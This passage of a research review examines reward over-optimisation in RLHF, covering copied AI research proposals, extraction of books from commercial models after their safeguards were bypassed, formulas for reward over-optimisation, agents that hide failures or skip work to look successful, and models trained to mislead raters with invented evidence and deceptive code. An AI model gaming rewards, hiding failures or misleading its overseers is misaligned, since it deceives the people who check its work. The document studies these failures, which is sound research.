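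One proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", appears in both studies. It describes a way to estimate how far to trust a model's answer. The reviewers in 2024 gave it an average overall score of 6, well above the average of 4.68 for human-written proposals. Gupta and Pruthi's experts matched its method step by step to a 2023 paper, and that paper's authors agreed with the match. The proposal renamed the parts of the method, using "resonance graph", for example, for what the paper called a weighted adjacency matrix (a table of how strongly items are connected). It is a real counterpart of the rewritten novel in the thought experiment.

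Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, found none of the confirmed sources, and OpenScholar, a search system with 45 million papers, found one. To test detection on more cases, Gupta and Pruthi had OpenAI's GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers and measured how often two models recognised the copying.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
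| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and an academic search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

When given the source, both models recognised the copying almost nine times in ten. Most failures came from not finding the source, as expected from the argument about the library. GPT-4o probably did better than the other model when given only the proposal because it had written the copies. Turnitin and OpenScholar caught none of the 36 copies in a sample. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the test didn't measure how often a model would wrongly flag an original one. The test was also easier than real cases, because each copy had a single source.

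The system that wrote the proposals runs the search-engine check on them, but the check removes only about 1 percent, and the documents that the experts scored 5 had all passed a similar check. Having a model do the whole review would probably not help. The best AI judge that Si and colleagues tried agreed with the human reviewers 53.3 percent of the time, and *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews focus less on novelty than expert reviews do.

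Gupta and Pruthi also asked models to cite their sources, a crude form of the report that Taylor and colleagues wanted from the story writer. The models mostly cited a few well-known papers, so a request alone did not produce a useful list. Nobody had trained the models to report their sources, so whether training would help remains untested.

Nobody had rewarded these systems for copying, either. The developers of the proposal system prompted an existing model for new ideas and did not train it on the reviewers' scores. The two studies therefore show that copying takes a lot of work to detect, but not whether training on scores causes it. "Semantic Resonance" scored 6, so a copied idea can do well with expert reviewers. But training would favour copying in general only if copied ideas scored higher on average than the original ideas the system could have written, and one proposal cannot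 show that.

### Rating a plan before its results exist

A reviewer with enough time could have found the paper behind "Semantic Resonance", but no search could show whether an untried method works. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by randomly assigning proposals from the 2024 study to 43 researchers, who carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. The researchers spent an average of about 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the data, but not the method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know which ideas were human, scored the finished projects.

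| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas also finished with higher scores, but that result is less certain. Their lead is significant on every measure except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but on no measure if each idea counts once. Counting ideas is safer because reviews of the same project are not independent.

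The reviewers' comments explain much of the drop. Before the experiments, they often scored a proposal on the assumption that it would work. Afterwards, they could see that a method barely improved on a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or had never been tested against a strong competitor. In six AI projects, the researchers ran a cheaper automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human judges. Reviewers could hold this against those projects, but excluding all six did not change the conclusion.

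The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since running an experiment does not change how original an idea is. Novelty and excitement scores were closely correlated in 2024, so disappointment with the results may have lowered both.

Selection may also explain part of the result. The human writers submitted one idea each, whereas the AI ideas had won a tournament. If the model that judged the tournament selected for the same superficial features that appealed to the human reviewers, the winners would have looked unusually good until the experiments were run. The study cannot separate this effect from a general weakness of AI ideas, and it covers only ideas about prompting.

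A score for a plan is partly a prediction of its results. A policy trained on such scores could earn high rewards by describing impressive results in its plans, whether or not it could achieve them. Rewarding the actual results would avoid this, but obtaining them would take 103 hours of work, nearly 200 times as long as the 32 minutes a reviewer spent on a proposal. Scores for novel outlines have the same problem, but scores for finished stories do not.

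### How much of a published book a model can reproduce

A model can copy a novel from memory only if it has stored the novel in some form. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly as in the original, and kept asking for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order.

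When simply asked, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then reproduced 95.8 percent of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4 percent.

These are extreme cases. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model had memorised unusually well, yet most of their experiments recovered 10 percent or less. The procedure failed at the first step for a novel from July 2025, which was too recent to be in the training data. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

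In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested a request closer to an ordinary story prompt than asking a model to continue a famous book. They gave GPT-4o plot summaries of short excerpts from 81 copyrighted books and asked it to write each passage in the author's style. It followed the plots in its own words and never copied more than 26 words in a row. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and two other models to turn summaries of other books into the books' original text. After this training, the models copied passages of more than 460 words, and the researchers report that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books.

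*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) disputes the percentages. Cooper, who worked with Ahmed on the earlier study, points out that they include any match of five words or more, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt. Researchers normally require a match of about 37 words as evidence of memorisation. The summaries may also have given away some of the wording. Cooper also objects that the disputed paper has no controls for chance matches, although a version of it describes two and puts the chance level well below the results.

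Liu and colleagues' breakdown supports part of this criticism. When they trained and tested on different authors, 76.6 percent of the words they counted as reproduced were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in passages of 50 words or more. But the long passages covered 68.9 percent of *Coraline*, a children's novel by Neil Gaiman. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine reproduction and finds it plausible that further training could reveal a lot of memorised text. The dispute is mainly about how much of a typical book these models can reproduce.

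These results do not show that ordinary stories are copies. Someone who asks for a new story does not supply the opening of an old one or ask for its exact words, and GPT-4o copied little before the extra training, even when it had a summary of the real scene. That training taught the models to imitate real books, so the results do not show what training on readers' scores would do. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that when models were given ordinary prompts, 7 to 15 percent of their text matched text on the internet word for word. Short matches can be common phrases, and the paper found that long copied passages were rare.

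Measures of word-for-word copying would also miss a novel that copied another's plot in different words. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the opening of *A Game of Thrones* to continue, it reproduced no passage long enough for such measures to count, but they noticed characters and plot elements from the book in different words. Some resemblance was likely because the model had seen the opening, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from a few examples. If a model borrowed a plot unprompted, finding the source would take readers who know the genre and suspect copying, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did with the research proposals.

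## OpenAI's 2019 story-continuation models and the limits of a learned reward

Nobody had trained the proposal-writing systems on their reviewers' scores. Ziegler and colleagues had done something similar with fiction in 2019, when they trained a language model on raters' choices between continuations of book passages. The model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, or weights. Given between 32 and 64 tokens of a book, it added 24 more, about a sentence or two. The results are too old to show how well models write now, but the experiment shows the procedure on an easy case, since the raters could see everything they had to judge.

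### Happy and descriptive continuations

To train one model, raters supplied by the company Scale AI chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. They had to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. To train another model, they chose the most "vividly descriptive" continuation, counting only physical details such as how a scene looked, sounded or smelled.

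About 5,000 human choices were enough to train each style, and four times as many brought no clear further gain. On 1,024 new passages, panels of three raters preferred the happy model's continuations to the starting model's 88 percent of the time, and the descriptive model's 86 percent of the time. The researchers also trained a model on scores from a program that had learned to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices to this one in 77 percent of passages.

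In one published example, villagers are terrified of some men, and three characters walk up to a senior constable at a police station. The starting model continued with ordinary dialogue, but in all three samples from the happy model, the officer smiles. The raters were asked to pick happy sentences, not to judge whether a smile suited the scene. Three samples can't show how often this happened, but apart from the KL penalty, the reward favoured little besides happiness. The researchers adjusted that penalty during training to hold the KL divergence near 10 for the happy model and 6 for the descriptive one. In a test with a smaller model and the automatic score, a looser limit allowed higher scores but made the text less natural.

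### Summaries that copied their source

The same researchers used 60,000 choices to train models that summarised news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. Raters preferred the results to summaries written by people for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues found these figures worrying because the models copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for posts and 98 percent for articles. Raters liked the source's first three sentences even more, preferring them to the trained model's summaries for 55 percent of posts and 60 percent of articles.

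The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that the model learned to copy because copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and they had told the raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. They checked 30 summaries of posts and 30 of articles from each model themselves. The trained model's summaries were accurate for 26 posts and 29 articles. A model that had learned by imitating human summaries was accurate for only 8 posts and 19 articles, since it paraphrased more but often mixed up names.

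But that does not explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that raters looked mainly for copying because they could quickly check whether a sentence appeared in the source, which let them work faster. The agreement rates offer some support for this. When choosing the best of four summaries of a post, two raters agreed 46 percent of the time, a rater and a researcher 38 percent, and two researchers 61 percent. Raters who shared a rule of their own would agree with each other more than with researchers, although the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the gap between 46 and 38 percent. Unlike the overseer in the thought experiment about plagiarism, who cannot find the source, these raters had it in front of them and may have taken copying as a sign of quality.

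### A run with the sign reversed

One failure came from a coding error rather than the raters' judgment. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text raters would like least. Reversing the reward would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. Because the instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

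The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest letting any rater halt a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. The run went so badly wrong partly because the reward model had learned the raters' dislikes well enough to steer the reversed run precisely towards the worst text.

### Better ratings, and training past the best point

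Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 experiments, returned to Reddit summaries in 2020 and tried to improve the ratings. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, gave raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on these ratings, beat human-written summaries in 61 percent of comparisons. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, did so in 43 percent.

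The reward models also did well in tests. When raters made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8 percent of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97.2 percent of the time. It did worse when the improvement made the summary shorter, scoring the better version higher only 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for people.

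The researchers then used an earlier version of the reward model to test how much they could train a policy against it. They trained a series of policies with different KL penalties and had raters compare the output with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, their quality fell short of what the reward model predicted and then declined, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving.

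The tests on edited summaries used later reward models, so they do not show how the one that failed would have scored. They could not have settled the matter in any case, because they used edits of ordinary summaries, and a policy in training searches for unusual ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome of training depends much more on a reward's accuracy among the best responses than on its average accuracy. A score's accuracy can disappear as outputs improve. In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts words shared with a reference summary, matched raters' choices about 57 percent of the time for summaries from models that had only imitated people, and about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from the model trained on ratings.

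### The rise and fall as a formula

Mapping this curve in detail with human comparisons would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected responses or trained a model for a high proxy score and recorded the gold score.

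They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks one. This does not change the policy's weights, but the picked responses have different probabilities from the unpicked ones, and the KL divergence between the two is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The other method was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score follows

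best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In the first formula, α sets how fast true reward rises at the start, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The table uses invented values, with α = 1 throughout.

| d | KL divergence | Stories to choose from (n) | True reward if β = 0.1 | True reward if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
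| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 | −10 |

True reward peaks at d = α/(2β). When β is 0.1, it peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and by d = 10 it is back to 0, so the chosen story is no better than one taken at random. An editor would need about 200 billion stories to reach this peak, and so would never see the decline. When β is 0.2, the peak is only 1.25 and comes at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 stories. The safety of picking the best of many stories therefore depends heavily on β, which was smaller for larger proxy models.

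For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, true reward reaches about 1.4 at d = 2.7 and returns to 0 at d = 7.4. The coefficients of the two formulas are not comparable, because with the same α, a β of 0.1 would put this peak beyond d = 8,000. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same change in reward, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. They add that the second formula probably fails close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

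They found both formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from a theory. But they chose the first using data for n up to 1,000, then tested it on new data for n up to 60,000, and it still fitted well. Adding comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000. With fewer, the proxies did little better than guessing.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

In the earlier example, where a score is the sum of quality and surface appeal and the two are independent, the winners are worse than their scores suggest, but quality does not decline. Gao and colleagues connect that kind of loss with α and seek a different cause for the downward bend.

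Appeal may crowd out quality because a short story has a limited length. Early in training, the policy can improve both by removing clumsy sentences. Suppose that after these easy gains, another page of lush description adds 1.5 points of appeal but displaces a scene worth 1 point of quality. The score rises by half a point, so training favours the exchange even though the story gets a full point worse. Gao and colleagues mention a theoretical model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that produces curves very like their own. In that model, the score leaves out some of the things that matter.

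The reward model's scores may also be wrong for text unlike its training data, as in the earlier example of answer length, and each training step moves the policy further from that data. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main cause of the decline they measured. They interpret the smaller β of larger reward models as a sign that those models score unfamiliar text more accurately. But their experiment does not separate the two causes.

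New comparisons can correct the reward model's own errors, but not a taste for lush description that the raters share. Experiments with the gold model cannot measure how much harm such a taste would do, because they treat the gold model's labels as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

### Rare but enormous errors

Errors that are independent of quality can also defeat the training if a few of them are large enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. What a KL penalty can prevent depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, which means that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If it does, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the starting model close to zero and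 no gain in true quality.

For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. The starting model then writes one story in a billion with an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such stories 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average reward for a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that instead writes one story in every 100,000 with an error above a million also gains at least 10 points, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The penalty is then tiny, and nearly all the stories are as good as before. If the error followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising errors above 1,000 to 1 percent of stories would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

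Kwa and colleagues claim only that the penalty does not rule out such a policy, not that training must find one. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality under the best policy rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although those for random strings of tokens were ambiguous in one set. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence in 1 percent of responses would have raised the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point, with a KL divergence of about 13 because the starting model was so unlikely to write it. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, but *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed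 Rewards* (2026) also describes widely used open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt, and its experiments use artificially heavy-tailed rewards for that reason. A score with a fixed maximum, such as a mark out of ten, avoids the problem.

Heavy tails are therefore a doubtful explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, although their reward models may have differed from the open ones. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that errors and quality are not independent. In their example, very good and very bad stories are scored exactly, and only middling stories get noisy scores. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, an exactly scored story must be ten standard deviations above average to score 10. A middling story can reach the same score with an error of about five standard deviations, which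 is rare but far more common. The highest scores therefore go almost entirely to middling stories, even though the noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall in quality has appeared well beyond the original experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fitted direct preference optimisation and related methods, with OpenAI's GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes.

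The effect of the policy's own size is less certain. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, but they tried only those two sizes, as *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out. That paper also cites a result for direct methods in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

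A clearer revision concerns the number of comparisons, for which Gao and colleagues had found no neat formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible responses, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. They assume that true reward follows a normal distribution. The first limit, K, applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point can shift only a little probability towards better responses. The second applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so the data cannot guide the policy to anything better than the best relevant response among them.

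The second limit rises slowly with more data. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises it by only 37 percent, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. This limit also suggests how much KL divergence to allow, since going much beyond log(pM) cannot add any gain and risks over-optimisation. For the 5,000 choices in the 2019 story experiments, the two limits are equal at a KL divergence of about 9 if p is 1. Ziegler and colleagues had chosen 6 and 10, but a realistic p would be smaller, and the match may be a coincidence.

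Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The best gold score rose with the square root of log M, as predicted, but plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape. The theorem gives an upper bound on quality but does not explain why quality falls beyond the peak. They have not yet tested the result with human raters or on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

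Gao and colleagues also predicted that splitting the training into k rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh comparisons, would add βd log k to the final reward. By this formula, a second round adds 0.69βd and a fourth adds only 0.29βd. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and a gold model in place of raters. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, and it decreased most when each new reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and every variant still showed a little over-optimisation after the fourth. Restarting each round from the original policy was the safe choice, because policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early damage.

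*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies the question in creative writing, using language models as judges in place of the usual reward model. It compares judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and reports that doing better on a fixed set of texts does not necessarily make a judge's rewards better for training. Larger judges did help when they gave a verdict without reasoning first, even when they were larger than the model being trained.

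## Raters who were persuaded by wrong answers

Gao and colleagues treated their gold model's labels as correct, so their experiments could not show what training does when the rater is mistaken. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study that case mathematically. Their rater has clear preferences and applies them sensibly, but sees only part of what the policy did and has to guess the rest.

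In their examples, the policy is an agent that runs commands on someone's computer, and the rater reads a log of the results. Different runs can leave the same log. The rater therefore gives each possible run a probability and judges the log by the average:

apparent value of a log = sum over possible runs of (rater's probability for the run × true value of the run)

The rater then chooses between two logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent values in place of true ones. Lang and colleagues show that even with unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns these apparent values and trains the policy to maximise them. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem. They expect the problem to be at least as bad in practice, because real people are less consistent than the rater they model.

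A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the shortfall in the other direction. For the averages over everything a policy does,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two distortions, each relative to the truly best policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher apparent value and a higher overestimation error than the best policy, so its results look better than they are. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error but also a lower true value. The rater gets better evidence of the policy's merits, but the work is worse as a result. Their example is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was sound, which leaves no time to plan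 the next step.

They prove that if a given run always leaves the same log, and training picks a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show at least one of the two distortions. The chosen policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side can be larger only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower. The proof does not assume that the policy intends to deceive anyone.

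### An installation that leaves no trace

One of their examples shows both distortions. An agent is supposed to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. Suppose Python alone is worth 1 point and both together are worth 6. The NumPy installation succeeds half the time, and a failure lowers the score to 0. By default, the log records only failures, so a successful NumPy installation leaves the same short log as no attempt. The agent can also switch on a long log that proves the success, but the rater dislikes reading it, so a success is then worth only 5.

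A trusting rater who sees the short log thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the agent installed NumPy, and so values the log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. A suspicious rater thinks the chance is 10 percent and values the same log at 1.5.

| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent to the trusting rater | Apparent to the suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy, short log | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
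| Installs NumPy, long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Skipping NumPy always leaves the short log, whereas installing it leaves the short log half the time and an error message the other half. Training favours an agent that skips the work and gets credit for it when the rater's trust is above 30 percent, as with the trusting rater. Below that, as with the suspicious rater, it favours an agent that gives up half a point of true value to prove what it did. Training doesn't favour the best option at any level of trust.

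A historical novel poses a similar choice. A policy gains nothing by getting the period details right if readers already assume they are accurate, but if readers assume they are invented, it gains by adding dates and sources that slow the story down.

In a second example, the agent can suppress error messages. A successful installation is worth 11, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5, and stopping before the risky step 1. If a log doesn't mention the installation and the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped early or hid a failure, the rater will value the log at −2 on average. This is higher than the −4 for a visible failure, so training favours hiding failures until the rater thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above five in six.

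But such suspicion can also lead a rater to penalise a good decision. If the installation succeeds only one time in ten, the agent should stop early and collect its 1 point. A rater who is 90 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure values the log of that decision at −4.4. Trying the installation in full view has an average value of −2.5, so training favours trying it. In tests with simulated raters, the agents' behaviour changed almost exactly where the formulas predicted.

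### What knowing the rater's beliefs would repair

Ordinary RLHF goes wrong here partly because training treats each choice as if the rater had seen everything. Lang and colleagues ask what would happen if the developers knew exactly what the rater believed when they saw each log.

In the NumPy example, this solves the problem. Suppose clearly visible runs have shown that Python with a failed NumPy installation is worth 0, and that the failure itself lowers the value by 1. Python alone must then be worth 1. The trusting rater values the short log at 5.5, so the value x of a success with a short log must satisfy 0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, which gives the correct value, 6. The procedure can now reward the installation itself instead of the log.

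In the example with suppressed errors, knowing the rater's beliefs is not enough to determine the reward function. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the rater's choices determine only a weighted average of the values of the two kinds of success. A reward function could assign a very high value to success with errors suppressed and a very low value to success without suppression, and still fit every comparison. A policy trained on that reward would learn to suppress errors.

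Lang and colleagues tried both methods on simulated raters in four settings. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck because the choices had left the reward ambiguous there too. They also construct a case where a reward that fits all the choices leads to a worse policy than ignoring the rater's beliefs would.

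Where no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. It is much less clear how to find out what those beliefs are. They differ from person to person, and nobody holds a probability for every state of a complicated system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features they care about.

The repair also assumes that the training procedure has access to the whole run even though the rater doesn't. A full record of an agent's commands might provide that access. A copied story may have no such record, and knowing that readers suspect one story in ten isn't enough to identify which one to penalise. Lang and colleagues mention two other options: mixing a few expensive ratings based on a full view with many cheap ones, and letting the rater question the policy about what happened. Questioning the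 policy brings back Christiano's problem of getting a truthful report.

### Three minutes to check an answer

A rater's mistakes are easy to count when questions have right and wrong answers. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the rater either accepts or rejects each answer, overestimation is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a language model changed such mistakes by human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

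Their first task used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them stories, averaging about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, had to choose between the two and argue for its choice. It had first learned to imitate answers and arguments written by people.

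They trained it with two reward models. The task-specific reward was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, collected in an earlier study of debate. The general reward was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask questions and compare two models' answers.

The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every official test, about 34 per problem. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues watched how their raters worked and designed a reward to imitate them. The raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward in training if it passed the two easiest official tests. The raters' verdicts correlated with this reward at 0.59, nearly as strongly as with one another (0.63) and more strongly than with true correctness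 (0.49).

For the final evaluation, 35 people recruited through the freelance site Upwork judged the answers about stories. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had already dismissed applicants who agreed blindly with the model or tested carelessly. They paid more for correct verdicts and did not tell raters whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

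| Setup | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from the model failing different questions. After training with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

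The raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes for the stories in both conditions, and for the programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 percent of raters, depending on the setup, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people. The average increase was clearly significant for the stories but only just significant for the programs (p = 0.049), which had ten raters.

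### How the answers persuaded

Both versions of the story model invented evidence for wrong answers. Before training, the invented passages were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the model defended one answer throughout and supplied evidence that seemed to fit, including made-up statistics in one case. One rater said the statement and statistics had settled the matter. The model also quoted real sentences that seemed to support the wrong answer. These are harder to catch than invented passages because a rater who looks for the quotation will find it.

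The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests a rater typically tried. One passed only 26.8 percent of the official tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 percent but failed the first test the rater wrote. The trained model's wrong programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first. They were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Raters who could not follow the code relied on their tests, and the training reward had imitated that check.

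As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on true correctness and had people judge their answers to a subset of 160 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the story questions, the reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so its explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. The control suggests that the models learned to persuade because the reward was flawed, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

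Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity rather than its text. They adapted a method that had detected bad code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had trained to write it. The method did little better than guessing on their own model. A detector that works on a model deliberately trained to deceive may therefore miss errors that a flawed reward has made convincing.

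### What the policy and the reward model were not shown

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as a standard one, in which misleading behaviour arises without anyone intending it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute this. They had planned to build on the experiment, and noticed that their copies of the trained story model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

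Chandna and colleagues found two likely reasons in the code. The training program cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. Because the policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not identify it, almost the only way to raise the score was to make the argument more convincing.

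The original researchers defended the missing passage as part of the design. They argued that people with limited time cannot check a long article, so a reward model without the article imitates a realistic rater. They also said that widely used training software often cuts texts short, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones.

The defence of the reward model has some force, because a rater in a hurry judges partly by how an argument sounds. But the raters in the final evaluation had the passage and could at least search it for a quotation, while the reward model could not. Judges in the earlier study of debate also lacked the whole story, but a tool told them which quotations were genuine. The defence also does not explain why the policy could not read the story. The 2024 paper mentions neither restriction.

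Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story experiment with the general reward, using the newer Llama 3.1. They gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50 percent.

They conclude that the missing text caused the original result, but their experiments do not establish that. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new instructions may have been enough to stop the decline. The comparison does show that access to the story accounts for most of the gain in accuracy.

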